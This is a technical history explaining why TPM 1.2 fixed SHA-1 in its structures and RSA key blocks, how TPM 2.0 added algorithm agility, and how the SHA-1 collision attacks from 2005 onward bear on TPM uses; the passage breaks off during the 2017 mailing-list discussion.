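# From TPM 1.2's fixed SHA-1 to TPM 2.0's selectable algorithms

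## What a Trusted Platform Module does with hashes and signatures

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor now in most PCs and many servers and network devices. It holds cryptographic keys, records which software a machine loads as it starts, and signs reports about that record. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, publishes the specifications. Manufacturers shipped more than a billion TPMs of the older generation, TPM 1.2. Windows 11 requires the current generation, TPM 2.0.

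TPM 1.2 has a single hash function, SHA-1, fixed in its data structures. After cryptographers found a weakness in SHA-1 in 2005, TCG designed TPM 2.0 so that each structure specifies the algorithm it uses. A second change is under way because a large quantum computer would break the public-key algorithms that both versions rely on. TCG added post-quantum signatures to the TPM 2.0 specification in March 2026.

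### Forms and jobs

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, in a tamper-resistant package. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm also make firmware TPMs, which are programs running in a protected mode of the main processor. Cloud providers offer virtual TPMs, one for each virtual machine, where the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) does the chip's work. All three types accept much the same commands, but an attacker has to break something different in each: the physical package, the processor's protected mode, or the hypervisor.

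The Trusted Computing Group calls its *TPM 2.0 Library* a library specification, a general description of everything a TPM 2.0 may do. Separate profiles specify what TPMs for PCs, mobile devices and other platforms must do. An algorithm can therefore be in the library for years without a given chip supporting it.

Key storage is the simplest of the TPM's jobs. The chip has little memory, so it keeps most keys outside itself. It generates a key pair internally, encrypts the private half under a storage key, and gives the encrypted bundle to the operating system to store on disk. When software needs the key, it loads the bundle back into the TPM, which decrypts it inside the chip. The top of this key hierarchy is a primary seed, a large random number that never leaves the TPM and from which the TPM derives its primary keys. The owner can also tie a secret to the state of the machine. Disk encryption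 often uses this feature so that the TPM releases the disk key only if the record of the boot has the expected value.

The TPM's other two jobs are keeping that record and signing reports about it. Both are easiest to see by following a single boot.

### One boot, step by step

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how an operator can remotely check a device such as a router that starts with its firmware, then a boot loader, then a Linux kernel.

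The first code to run is the root of trust for measurement, usually firmware in the boot flash. A root of trust is a component whose correct behaviour everyone has to assume, because nothing beneath it checks it. Before this code lets the next program run, it computes a hash (a short, fixed-length fingerprint) of that program and sends the hash to the TPM. The next program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. Engineers call this procedure measured boot and each hash a measurement.

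The TPM keeps the measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). No software can write a value of its choice into a PCR used for the boot. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM joins the new measurement *m* to the old contents and hashes the two together:

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ m)`

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". If the register starts at zero and the TPM adds measurements of three programs, the result is H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). A register the size of one hash can take in thousands of measurements, and changing any of them, or their order, gives a different final value.

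Now suppose that an attacker has replaced the router's boot loader. The firmware hashes the loader before starting it, so the evidence is already in the TPM when the attacker's first instruction runs. The malicious loader can extend the register further, but it can't take anything out. To get back to the value that a clean boot would have given, it would have to find a measurement that hashes, together with the present contents, to exactly that value. Resetting the register is no help either, since in a sound design a reset also sends the machine back to the root of trust for measurement. (The TPM does nothing to stop the bad loader from running. Blocking unapproved software is the task of a separate mechanism, secure boot.)

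A TPM has between eight and twenty-four PCRs, and by convention different kinds of software are measured into different ones. On PCs, the initial firmware is measured into PCR 0, the operating system's loader into PCR 4 and the secure-boot policy into PCR 7. Even-numbered registers are mostly for code, and the odd-numbered register after each is for the matching configuration. This split lets an administrator update the loader without changing the firmware's value.

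A PCR value doesn't show which measurements produced it, so each time a program extends a PCR, it also adds an entry to an event log with the measurement and a hint about where it came from. The log is unsigned and stored in ordinary memory, so malware can edit it, but malware can't make the edited log match the PCRs.

Once the router is on the network, a remote computer, the verifier, sends it a nonce, which is a random number for one use only. The TPM takes the current PCR values (in practice a single hash over them), adds the nonce, and signs the result with a key that stays inside the chip. This signed statement is a quote, and the process of asking for it and judging it is remote attestation. The router returns the quote along with the log, and the verifier goes through a series of checks:

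1. The signature must be valid under a key that the verifier trusts.
2. The nonce must be the one it sent, or the router may be replaying an old quote.
3. The verifier replays the log, extending imaginary PCRs with each entry in turn. The results must match the signed values.
4. The measurements in the log must match reference values, which normally come from the software's maker.

Early in a boot, the programs and their order are fixed, so there is one correct PCR value, and the log is useful mainly for finding out what went wrong. After the operating system starts, programs load in an unpredictable order. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that there may then be no single good value, so the verifier has to judge the log entry by entry.

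The scheme has limits that no hash function would remove. If an attacker subverts the root of trust for measurement, no later measurement can be trusted, and the TPM's maker can't vouch for that root because its code lies outside the TPM. Measured boot also measures programs only as they load, so the PCRs don't change if an attacker takes over a running program in memory.

### From the endorsement key to the attestation key

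A signature on a quote proves little unless the verifier has some reason to believe that the signing key is inside a real TPM, because anyone can generate a key pair on a laptop and sign a made-up set of favorable PCR values.

Each TPM has an endorsement key (EK), and the TPM's maker usually signs a certificate for its public half, stating in effect that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. The designers worried that a key that signed everything would permanently identify the machine and its user, so the usual endorsement key can only decrypt. The TPM signs quotes with a separate attestation key, which it creates for that purpose, and it can have many such keys.

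An encrypted challenge links the two keys:

1. The machine sends a certificate authority its endorsement certificate and the public half of the new attestation key.
2. The authority checks the maker's signature on the certificate.
3. It encrypts a random secret so that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover it, and binds the secret to a hash of the attestation key's public description.
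4. The TPM decrypts the challenge and releases the secret only if it holds the attestation key in question.
5. The machine sends the secret back, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

In an older variant, the authority encrypted the finished certificate instead of a challenge. The change history in Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) describes the challenge as the more likely use. Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) adds guidance for verifiers that also want trustworthy evidence of the TPM's firmware version before accepting the key.

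If the attestation key could sign any data, malware could write a false quote and have the TPM sign it. The attestation key is therefore a "restricted" key. TPM 2.0 begins every statement it generates with a fixed four-byte tag (FF 54 43 47 in hexadecimal, whose last three bytes spell TCG in ASCII), and it will not use a restricted key to sign outside data that starts with this tag.

Makers of network equipment can skip the privacy step because a router has no personal privacy to protect. They install an attestation key at the factory and certify it under the same serial number as the device's identity key. Without matching serial numbers, a compromised router could prove its own identity and then pass along a quote from a healthy router.

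### Three ways to attack a hash

Everything above assumes that different programs have different hashes. That can't be literally true, as there are far more possible programs than hash values. What a good hash function offers is that nobody can find the exceptions, and cryptographers distinguish three versions of the task:

- **Preimage:** given a hash value, find any input that produces it.
- **Second preimage:** given a fixed input, find a different one with the same hash.
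- **Collision:** find any two different inputs with the same hash. The attacker chooses both.

For an ideal hash of *n* bits, finding a preimage or second preimage takes about 2ⁿ attempts, because each guess has one chance in 2ⁿ of hitting the target. Finding a collision takes far fewer attempts, because any two hashes may match. Among *q* hashes there are roughly *q*²/2 pairs, so a collision becomes likely once *q* is near 2ⁿᐟ².

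| Task | 160-bit hash (such as SHA-1) | 256-bit hash (such as SHA-256) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 2⁸⁰ | 2¹²⁸ |
| Second preimage | 2¹⁶⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| Preimage | 2¹⁶⁰ | 2²⁵⁶ |

These estimates of the work required assume an attacker who knows no flaw in the function. A flaw can reduce the work needed for one attack without reducing it for the others.

Whether an attacker needs a second preimage or only a collision depends on who the attacker is. An outsider who wants a malicious boot loader to pass for one the vendor has already published needs a second preimage. An insider at the vendor who can prepare both a harmless loader for approval and a harmful one with the same hash for later use needs only a collision. Fedorkow and colleagues warn designers about collisions because a verifier cannot detect an implant whose hash equals the reference value.

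Not every TPM job would fail along with the hash, though. The jobs rest on different kinds of cryptography:

| Job | Rests mainly on | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the boot in PCRs and log | Hash | Passing off one program as another |
| Signing a quote | Signature over a hash | Reporting a clean boot from a compromised machine |
| Vouching for the endorsement key | The maker's signature | Passing off a fake TPM as genuine |
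| Certifying an attestation key | Public-key encryption | Getting a certificate for a key outside any TPM |
| Keeping keys on disk | Symmetric encryption and a keyed hash in TPM 2.0, RSA encryption in TPM 1.2 | Reading or altering stored keys |

### What a quantum computer would break

RSA is secure only as long as nobody can factor very large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on the difficulty of a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Shor's algorithm, from 1994, exploits a periodic structure in both problems to solve them in a practical number of steps on a quantum computer. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could take the public half of an attestation key from its certificate, compute the private half, and sign any quote without access to the TPM. The attacker could compute the private half of the endorsement key in the same way.

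Hash functions have no such structure to exploit. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's search algorithm, reduces the number of steps needed to find a preimage from 2ⁿ to about 2ⁿᐟ². For a 256-bit hash that still leaves 2¹²⁸ steps, most of which have to run one after another. *On PQC Migration and Crypto-Agility* (Wiesmaier, Geißler et al., 2021) lists RSA among the schemes that a strong quantum computer will break, and counts the SHA-2 and SHA-3 hash families as quantum-resistant. So the PCRs could stay much as they are. The signatures and the public-key encryption behind the endorsement key need replacing. ML-DSA, a lattice-based signature scheme, could replace the current signatures.

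### Algorithm agility

How hard it is to replace an algorithm depends on how the designers prepared for it. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, defines cryptographic agility as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms in protocols, software, hardware and infrastructure while preserving security and ongoing operations. For a single computing system, the paper defines it as the ability to adopt new algorithms and stop using vulnerable ones without disruption. *Practical Evaluation of the Crypto-Agility Maturity Model* (2026) notes that the term has no settled meaning, but this definition is useful because it covers removing old algorithms as well as adding new ones.

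Removal tends to be the slow part. NIST standardised the AES cipher in 2001 and disallowed its predecessor, Triple DES, only in 2024.

Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, similarly calls an internet protocol agile when it can easily migrate from one set of algorithms to a better one over time. At a minimum, the protocol needs an algorithm identifier, a field that names the algorithm in use. Without one, changing the algorithm requires a new version of the protocol or something equally drastic. Even with an identifier, people still have to write and deploy the new code and switch off the old algorithm, which administrators hesitate to do for fear of cutting off older equipment. Long-lived certificates make the change harder, since everyone who relies on one has to keep supporting the algorithm used to sign it.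 Offering a choice of algorithms also creates the risk of a downgrade attack, in which an attacker who can tamper with the selection gets the two sides to use the weakest algorithm they share.

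## How SHA-1 was built into TPM 1.2

TPM 1.2 has no identifier for its main hash function because its designers had settled on SHA-1 before any TPMs existed. *History of the TPM*, a book chapter on how the specifications developed, dates the choice to early 2000. The designers considered MD5, the most widely deployed hash, and SHA-1, the strongest commercial hash of the time. An MD5 hash is shorter, at 128 bits, so a brute-force collision search takes about 2⁶⁴ attempts, compared with about 2⁸⁰ for SHA-1. SHA-1 could also run in a small, cheap chip. The choice was lucky, because weaknesses in MD5 became apparent shortly afterwards.

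SHA-256 came too late for the first widely deployed TPM. NIST standardised it in August 2002, six months after the designers had finished that TPM's specification.

Cost shaped most of the design. PC makers would accept only a very cheap chip, so the designers moved everything that didn't have to be on it into software. They left out a symmetric cipher for the same reason, and that omission later turned out to matter a great deal for the hash.

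### From TPM 1.1b to TPM 1.2

The designers first worked as the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), whose members included Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. The alliance released its first public draft in August 2000 and reached version 1.1b, Trusted Computing Group's *TCPA Main Specification* (2002), on 22 February 2002. Trusted Computing Group's name was added to that document later. TCG formed only in spring 2003 and adopted the alliance's specifications, according to Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007).

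TPM 1.1b chips came out in 2003. They could already do a TPM's basic jobs, but RSA was the only kind of key they supported. IBM put them in its PCs first, HP and Dell followed, and by 2005 it was hard to find a commercial PC without a TPM. But chips from different vendors weren't interchangeable. In Trusted Computing Group's *Reflecting on the TPM* (2025), Monty Wiseman, who worked on the early specifications, recalls five or six vendors, each with its own interface. A PC maker that changed supplier needed a new driver and sometimes a new pin layout.

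TPM 1.2 was meant to fix this with a standard software interface and a mostly standard set of pins. *History of the TPM* puts its development in 2005–2009, which can only describe the later revisions, because revision 62, Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 2 TPM Structures* (2003), dates from 2 October 2003. The new version also had several features that users of 1.1b had missed:

- Chips had to resist an attacker who tries one password after another.
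- A small non-volatile memory, usually about 2 KB, gave the endorsement certificate a safe place. PC makers had been shipping it on the hard disk, which IT departments often erased on arrival.
- Direct anonymous attestation gave users a second way to prove that a key belongs to a real TPM without revealing which one. Privacy groups had complained that hardly anyone was running the certificate authorities on which the first way depended.

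None of this changed the hash. The group left all the existing programming interfaces unchanged so that software written for 1.1b would run unmodified on a 1.2 chip. This binary compatibility made the specification considerably more complicated, because each improvement to an old structure was added as a special case alongside it.

In TPM 1.1b, the structure that holds a key, TPM_KEY, could tie the key to a set of PCR values. The designers of 1.2 wanted it to also record the locality, meaning which part of the platform had sent a command. They couldn't change TPM_KEY, so they defined a second structure, TPM_KEY12, and required every chip to read and create both. TPM_KEY12 replaces the four-byte version number at the start of TPM_KEY with a two-byte tag and two zero bytes, so that the fields after it start in the same places.

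A longer hash would have needed the same treatment in nearly every structure that software exchanged with the chip.

### Where the specification fixed 20 bytes

Revision 85 of the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Main Part 2 TPM Structures* (2005) requires SHA-1 for every hash operation in version 1. The type that holds a hash, TPM_DIGEST, is an array of digestSize bytes. Because a SHA-1 hash is 20 bytes long, digestSize must be exactly 20, although the type's declaration allows "20 or greater".

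The designers acknowledged in a comment beside the definition that "algorithm agility is lost due to fixing the hash at 20 bytes" and that any change would require a new version of the specification. An earlier, shorter comment in the 2002 specification gives a hardware reason, the "dramatic effect" of digest size on the implementation of a chip. The later wording was still in revision 111, as reproduced in a header file in QEMU, an open-source machine emulator.

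The reason given in 2005 was that the chip uses digests internally for more than hashing. An authorisation secret, which works like a password for a key, is also 20 bytes long, and the chip has to store and encrypt these secrets. Nonces are 20 bytes too. Two of the types derived from TPM_DIGEST hold random numbers used as seeds for direct anonymous attestation. Twenty bytes had become the chip's standard size for short cryptographic values, so changing the hash would have affected many fields that don't contain one.

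| Structure or type | Purpose | 20-byte values |
|---|---|---|
| TPM_PCRVALUE | Contents of one PCR | The whole value |
| TPM_COMPOSITE_HASH | One hash over several PCRs | The whole value |
| TPM_NONCE | Protection against replay | The whole value |
| TPM_SECRET | Authorisation secret | The whole value |
| TPM_PCR_INFO | PCR state to which a key or data is tied | digestAtRelease, digestAtCreation |
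| TPM_STORE_ASYMKEY | Private half of a stored key | usageAuth, migrationAuth, pubDataDigest |
| TPM_SEALED_DATA | Data that the TPM releases only in a given state | authData, tpmProof, storedDigest |
| TPM_QUOTE_INFO | Statement that the TPM signs in a quote | digestValue, externalData |

**Boot measurements.** Each time the chip extended a PCR, it ran SHA-1 over 40 bytes, made up of the PCR's current 20-byte value and the new 20-byte measurement. The measurements were also SHA-1 hashes, and the firmware could have the TPM compute them. The designers exposed the chip's hash engine for this purpose because code that runs very early in a boot may have only restricted access to the main processor.

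A TPM 1.2 quote uses SHA-1 in three places, and the verifier cannot request another algorithm. First, each PCR value comes from a chain of SHA-1 hashes. Second, the chip puts the PCR values that the verifier requested into a list, TPM_PCR_COMPOSITE, and hashes the list with SHA-1. It places this hash in a 48-byte structure, TPM_QUOTE_INFO, which also holds a four-byte version number, the four letters QUOT and the verifier's 20-byte nonce. Third, the chip signs TPM_QUOTE_INFO with an identity key, the TPM 1.2 name for an attestation key. The only signature scheme that the specification allows for such a key starts by hashing the structure with SHA-1.

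**Authorisation.** A program that wants to use a protected key has to prove that it knows the key's secret, and it does so without sending the secret to the chip. The proof is an HMAC, a keyed hash that only someone with the secret can compute:

1. The program hashes the parameters of its command with SHA-1.
2. It joins this hash to a nonce from the TPM, a nonce of its own and a one-byte flag that controls whether the session stays open. Together they make 61 bytes.
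3. It computes the HMAC of those 61 bytes and sends the 20-byte result along with the command. In the simpler of the two main protocols, the key for the HMAC is the secret itself. In the other it is a value derived from the secret for one session.
4. The TPM makes the same calculation and carries out the command only if the results match.

The chip's replies carry an HMAC in the same format, so any program that used a protected key needed SHA-1 in its own code or in a library it called.

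**Sealed data.** When a program seals a disk key to a machine state, the TPM encrypts TPM_SEALED_DATA and places it in an unencrypted wrapper that lists the PCR values required for release. An attacker can edit the wrapper, so the encrypted part includes storedDigest, a SHA-1 hash of the wrapper's other fields, to detect changes. It also includes tpmProof, a random number that each TPM keeps secret and uses to recognise data it sealed.

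The last place SHA-1 appears is the padding that the chip adds before it encrypts anything with RSA. This is where the size of the hash reached a hard limit.

### One private key in one RSA encryption

The keys that a TPM 1.2 stores externally form a tree under the storage root key, a 2,048-bit RSA key that never leaves the chip. The TPM encrypts the private half of each of these keys directly with the RSA key above it.

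Most systems encrypt data with a fast symmetric cipher and use RSA only to encrypt the cipher's key, because RSA is slow and takes only a short message at a time. TPM 2.0 later adopted this method. The designers of 1.1b had ruled it out by leaving the symmetric cipher off the chip. The 2002 specification gives cost as the reason, and *History of the TPM* adds that a chip able to encrypt data in bulk would have run into trouble with export rules.

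That left only RSA, and for speed the chip had to load a key with a single RSA decryption. The Trusted Computing Group describes being able to protect one 2,048-bit RSA key with another as an "overriding design goal". The secret parts of the protected key therefore had to fit in one 256-byte RSA block.

Not all of that block is available. Storage keys must use a padding scheme called OAEP, in the variant with SHA-1. As well as the message, an OAEP block contains a random seed as long as one hash, a hash of an optional label, and two single bytes. For a hash of *h* bytes, the longest message is therefore

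`256 − 2h − 2 bytes`

With SHA-1 that gives 256 − 40 − 2 = 214 bytes. With SHA-256 it gives 256 − 64 − 2 = 190.

The TPM_STORE_ASYMKEY structure holds the private half of the key. A 2,048-bit RSA key is built from two primes of 1,024 bits (128 bytes) each, and storing both would take the entire block. The designers stored only one because the product of the two is public and accompanies the key unencrypted. The chip divides that product by the stored prime to recover the other.

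The remaining fields are one byte for the content type, four bytes for the prime's length and three 20-byte values. Two of the 20-byte values are secrets, one needed to use the key and the other to move it to another TPM. The third, pubDataDigest, is a hash of the key's public description, and it stops anyone from attaching a different description to the private key.

| Field | Bytes with SHA-1 | Bytes with SHA-256 |
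|---|---|---|
| payload (type of contents) | 1 | 1 |
| usageAuth | 20 | 32 |
| migrationAuth | 20 | 32 |
| pubDataDigest | 20 | 32 |
| Length of the prime | 4 | 4 |
| The prime | 128 | 128 |
| **Total** | **193** | **229** |
| Room in the RSA block | 214 | 190 |
| Left over | 21 | −39 |

The SHA-1 column agrees with the byte counts that the designers printed beside the structure in both the 2002 and the 2005 specifications. (They gave a range, 193 to 214 bytes, because they allowed makers to store private keys in other formats. The upper figure contains a small slip: the other fields take 61 bytes and the private key at most 151, which makes 212.)

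A longer hash enlarges both the structure and the padding, which leaves less space for the structure. If the hash is *h* bytes long, the structure takes 133 + 3*h* bytes and the available space is 254 − 2*h* bytes, so the key fits only if 5*h* is no more than 121. The longest hash that would have worked is 24 bytes, or 192 bits, so even SHA-224, at 28 bytes, is too long.

Lengthening the three fields but keeping SHA-1 in the padding would have made the structure 15 bytes too long, and changing only the padding would have made it three bytes too long. The one combination that fits, at 205 bytes, is a 32-byte pubDataDigest with 20-byte secrets and SHA-1 in the padding. That would have protected the link between a key and its description, but the chip would have needed two hash functions and two field sizes, and authorisation would still have depended on SHA-1.

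SHA-256 would have fit if both the outer and inner RSA keys had been at least about 2,700 bits long, but hardly anyone used keys that long, and they would have made the chip slower and more expensive. Splitting the structure across two RSA blocks would have doubled the number of slow decryptions at every step down the tree.

The limit applied mainly to keys. Sealed data has 65 bytes of overhead with SHA-1, which leaves 149 bytes in a single block for the owner's secret. With SHA-256, the overhead would be 101 bytes and would leave 89 bytes, still ample for a 32-byte disk key.

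In the 2025 recollections, David Challener, one of the designers, describes an evening at a blackboard with David Grawrock, who chaired the working group, counting the bits that would go into a single RSA encryption. He thinks they had about three bits left, and says that one more byte would have been too many. The published layout leaves more room, with 21 spare bytes for an ordinary key. He may be thinking of an earlier draft or another structure, or they may have been counting the largest private key the format allows, which leaves two bytes. In any of these cases, a hash 12 bytes longer would not have fit.

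### The algorithms that TPM 1.2 could identify

TPM 1.2 hard-coded its hash, SHA-1, but not its other algorithms. Algorithm identifiers existed before TPM 2.0. Even the 2002 specification has a type for them, with numbers for RSA, DES, Triple DES, SHA-1, HMAC and AES. By revision 85 the list had grown to ten entries, including three key sizes of AES. A chip had to support only RSA, SHA-1, HMAC and MGF1, a function that OAEP uses to mask the message. Makers could add numbers of their own.

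Each key carries one of these identifiers, along with separate numbers for its encryption and signature schemes. The designers fully defined only RSA keys, but they wrote that the general structure would not have to change when other public-key algorithms became available. They made no similar preparation for replacing SHA-1.

| What might change | Where TPM 1.2 identifies it | Choice in practice |
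|---|---|---|
| Hash for PCRs, quotes and authorisation | Nowhere | SHA-1 only |
| Public-key algorithm of a key | algorithmID | RSA only, with room for others |
| Length of an RSA key | keyLength | Variable, but 2,048 bits for the storage root key and identity keys |
| Encryption by a storage key | encScheme | OAEP with SHA-1 only |
| Signature by an identity key | sigScheme | RSA with SHA-1 only |
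| Signature by an ordinary signing key | sigScheme | Three RSA formats |
| Encryption of a new secret on its way to the chip | Entity type | XOR, or AES or Triple DES if the chip has them |

The row on ordinary signing keys includes the only real way to avoid SHA-1. One of the three formats let software compute and encode a hash itself, then send it to the chip for signing, so an application could have a TPM 1.2 sign a SHA-256 hash. Identity keys couldn't use that format, so attestation still depended on SHA-1.

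SHA-1 has a number in TPM 1.2's list of algorithms, where it is the only general-purpose hash, but TPM_DIGEST has no field for an algorithm identifier. The digests that the chip used to record and report a boot therefore lacked the identifier that Housley requires of an agile protocol. SHA-1 was also written into the names of the RSA schemes. The padding scheme is called TPM_ES_RSAESOAEP_SHA1_MGF1, so a version with another hash would have needed a new number.

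Structure tags might have given TPM 1.2 a way to adopt a longer hash. Each of its new structures begins with a tag that identifies the structure, so the group could have defined a second, longer version of each under a new tag, as it had done with TPM_KEY12. But chips would then have had to support two versions of nearly everything, and the longer key structure would still not have fitted into its RSA block.

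The group made no such attempt within version 1.2. It kept SHA-1 in later revisions of the specification, even after cryptographers published the first significant attack on the function in 2005. Revision 103 became an international standard in May 2009, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module — Part 2* (2009) still lists a SHA-1 engine among the components of a TPM.

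## The SHA-1 attacks and what they meant for TPM 1.2

*Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1* (Wang, Yin and Yu, 2005) showed how to find a SHA-1 collision with fewer than 2⁶⁹ hash computations. Brute force takes about 2⁸⁰, roughly 2,000 times as many.

SHA-1 processes its input in 64-byte blocks and carries a 160-bit internal state from each block to the next. The attack uses two messages that differ in two consecutive blocks. In the first block, the attacker changes a few carefully chosen bits and searches for a pair in which nearly all the resulting differences cancel out over SHA-1's 80 steps, leaving a small difference in the state. The attacker then searches for a second pair of blocks that produces the opposite difference, so that the two cancel and the hashes match. Each search takes about 2⁶⁸ computations. If the messages can differ in only one block, the method takes about 2⁹³ computations,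 more than brute force. This limit matters for TPM 1.2 because several of its structures fit into one block.

Wang and colleagues had run their attack only on a 58-step version of SHA-1, where they found a real collision with about 2³³ computations.

Standards bodies were alarmed nonetheless. In August 2004, NIST (2004) had published comments on breaks in older hash functions, with a title that included "Continued Security Provided by SHA-1". A year later, Wang had reduced the estimated work of finding a SHA-1 collision to 2⁶³ operations. Schneier (2005), in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1*, repeated a saying he had heard came from the National Security Agency: "Attacks always get better; they never get worse."

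The main worry was how long a replacement would take. That autumn NIST called 180 cryptographers to a workshop, which Chang and Dworkin summarised in *Workshop Report*. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University estimated that changing an algorithm in internet protocols takes at least five to seven years. John Kelsey of NIST recalled that people had ignored several years of warnings about MD5 until somebody produced a practical attack. An attendee from the hardware industry, however, wanted to wait until cryptographers knew whether SHA-256 was secure, because changing an algorithm in hardware is difficult and costly.

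The participants also disagreed about existing systems. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft opposed sorting SHA-1's uses into safe and unsafe, since each use would need its own security analysis and the effort would be better spent on new hash functions. Bellovin and Hugo Krawczyk of IBM were willing to keep SHA-1 where collisions do no harm, as in HMAC.

NIST (2006) drew the same distinction as Bellovin and Krawczyk. It accepted Wang's attack as practical because 2⁶³ computations were within reach of an attacker with large resources, although it knew of no collision yet. But it thought the attack mainly affected signatures where one party prepares a message and another signs it.

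### Trusted Computing Group's study

TCG had millions of chips to think about that could run nothing but SHA-1, so it had little choice but to sort. Trusted Computing Group's *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2*, which is undated, catalogues the uses of SHA-1 in the specifications and assesses what the 2005 attacks would do to each. (The group didn't rest on the result. It began work on the next version in 2005, according to Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*.)

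The study found two general protections. In many places the chip joins the data to a random number before hashing, and that number is either fresh or kept secret inside the chip. Most of the data it hashes also has a fixed format, which leaves an attacker few bits to adjust.

The random number works because an attacker has to prepare a collision in advance, starting from a known internal state. If the chip hashes an unpredictable number first, the state is different when the chip reaches the attacker's blocks, and they no longer collide. Krawczyk proposed the same remedy for signatures in general at the NIST workshop, calling it randomised hashing. A random number that comes only at the end gives no protection, because once two messages have reached the same state at the same length, adding identical text to both leaves their hashes equal.

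TCG admitted one exception, in TPM_Sign, the command that signs ordinary data. In one of the command's formats, the chip hashes the data itself, and the designers had "inadvertently" joined the data to a value outside the TPM's control. TCG doesn't name the value, but the description fits the nonce called replay in the TPM_SIGN_INFO structure. iPXE's *tdTPM_SIGN_INFO Struct Reference* lists this nonce ahead of the data. An authorised session has two nonces, and the designers had apparently used the one from the calling program.

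An attacker who can choose or predict that nonce knows the first 30 bytes of the structure: a two-byte tag, four fixed letters, the nonce and a four-byte length. They can then prepare two documents that produce the same hash when placed after those bytes, have the harmless one signed, and attach the signature to the other.

The flaw is real but narrow. A program that picks its nonces at random is safe, and an attacker with full use of the key doesn't need the flaw, since they can request a signature on the harmful document directly. The flaw also doesn't affect attestation because, as O'Reilly's *Conventional Security Services* explains, a TPM doesn't allow an identity key to be used with TPM_Sign.

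### Which uses depend on collision resistance

TCG concluded that, apart from this exception, the way the TPM uses SHA-1 protects "the TPM and its responses" from collision attacks. The structures described in the previous section mostly support this conclusion, though not always for the reasons TCG gave.

| Use of SHA-1 | What the hash covers | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Storing a key | The key's public description | Second preimage |
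| Sealing data | The unencrypted wrapper | Second preimage |
| Authorising a command | The command's parameters, then an HMAC | The secret, or a collision in one unlikely case |
| Extending a PCR | The old value and a 20-byte measurement | Second preimage |
| Signing a quote | 48 bytes, including the verifier's nonce | Second preimage |
| Certifying an attestation key | The certificate, with a hash that the authority chooses | Collision, if the applicant can predict the text |
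| Measuring a program | The whole program | Second preimage for an outsider, collision for an insider |

Key storage is the safest of these. To attach a different public description to a stored key, an attacker must match a hash already fixed inside the encrypted part. Making up a whole key is easier, since anyone can encrypt data under the public half of a storage key, but Osborn and Challener explain that the chip puts a secret "proof" value into the keys it creates and checks for it when software loads a key. That check would work even if collisions took no effort to find.

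Authorisation relies on HMAC, and an attacker without the key can't compute the hashes needed to search for a collision. When news of the attack came out, Schneier wrote in *SHA-1 Broken* that it didn't affect HMAC. TPM 1.2 still has a small gap, because the calling program hashes the command's parameters with plain SHA-1, without a key or a nonce, before computing the HMAC. An attacker who supplies a long parameter to an honest program and can alter the traffic between the program and the chip could replace that parameter with a colliding one without invalidating the HMAC. Few commands take a parameter with enough free space for this, and an attacker in that position usually has easier options.

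PCRs benefit from the one-block limit because the 40 bytes the chip hashes to extend a register fit into a single block, even with SHA-1's padding. Software can choose at most 20 of those bytes. Even without that limit, an attacker who has already started a bad loader needs a second preimage to return the register to its clean value.

TCG's argument about random numbers is weaker for quotes. Trusted Computing Group's *tpm commands specification* (2011) has the caller supply the nonce instead of having the chip generate it, and allows any other data in its place. The nonce is also the last field in the structure. Quotes are protected because the attacker needs a signature that fits the clean PCR values and the verifier's nonce, and can choose neither, so the attacker must find a second preimage. A verifier with predictable nonces would lose this protection, but it would already be open to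 replayed quotes.

NIST was most worried about certificates. If a certificate authority signs attestation certificates with SHA-1 and an applicant can predict the text around the public key, the applicant can prepare two colliding certificates and transfer the signature from one to the other. The authority can prevent this by switching to SHA-256, which requires no change to the TPM. Endorsement certificates are less exposed because the chip maker normally controls both the key and the text.

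A TPM can also use one of its keys to certify another. To do this, it hashes the second key's public modulus, which at 256 bytes is long enough to contain a collision. An attacker would have to construct such a modulus outside the chip and then import the key. But only migratable keys, which can move between TPMs, can be imported, and the 2011 specification does not let an identity key certify an ordinary migratable key.

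Collisions do threaten the measurement of programs. A program is thousands of blocks long, its author chooses nearly every byte, and its measurement is a plain SHA-1 hash. If two boot loaders collide, the TPM receives the same 20 bytes for both, and every later step of attestation works correctly. Fresh nonces and fixed formats can't help, because the collision occurs before the TPM is involved. A verifier could therefore accept the wrong program even if TCG was right about the TPM and its responses.

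### The first real collision and the insider

This weakness stayed theoretical for twelve years. *First Collision for Full SHA 1* (Stevens, 2017) says a key reason so many companies were reluctant to replace SHA-1 was that finding an actual collision had seemed impractical. In February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin) puts the work at 2⁶¹ SHA-1 computations on ordinary processors, or 2⁶⁴·⁷ on graphics processors.

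The two PDFs are an identical-prefix collision. Both files begin and end with the same bytes and differ only in two blocks of random-looking data in between. The researchers designed the shared beginning so that the few differing bits determine what a reader sees.

Within days, Metzger asked on the Cryptography mailing list whether breaks in SHA-1 affected TPMs. Gutmann (2017), in *TPM and SHA-1*, answered that the new collision affected no version of the TPM. He said the most common use of TPMs was key storage, for which problems with SHA-1 were irrelevant. He doubted that anyone used attestation where it was worth attacking, and asked whether an attack was feasible.

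The replies about its value were inconclusive. Moffat (2017) recalled conference talks by people from HP and Intel about OpenStack, a software platform for running clouds. Its scheduler could use TPM attestation to decide which servers should run a virtual machine. Moffat didn't know of anyone using this feature in production, though Stanley (2017) pointed out that OpenStack's administrator guide documented it in some detail.

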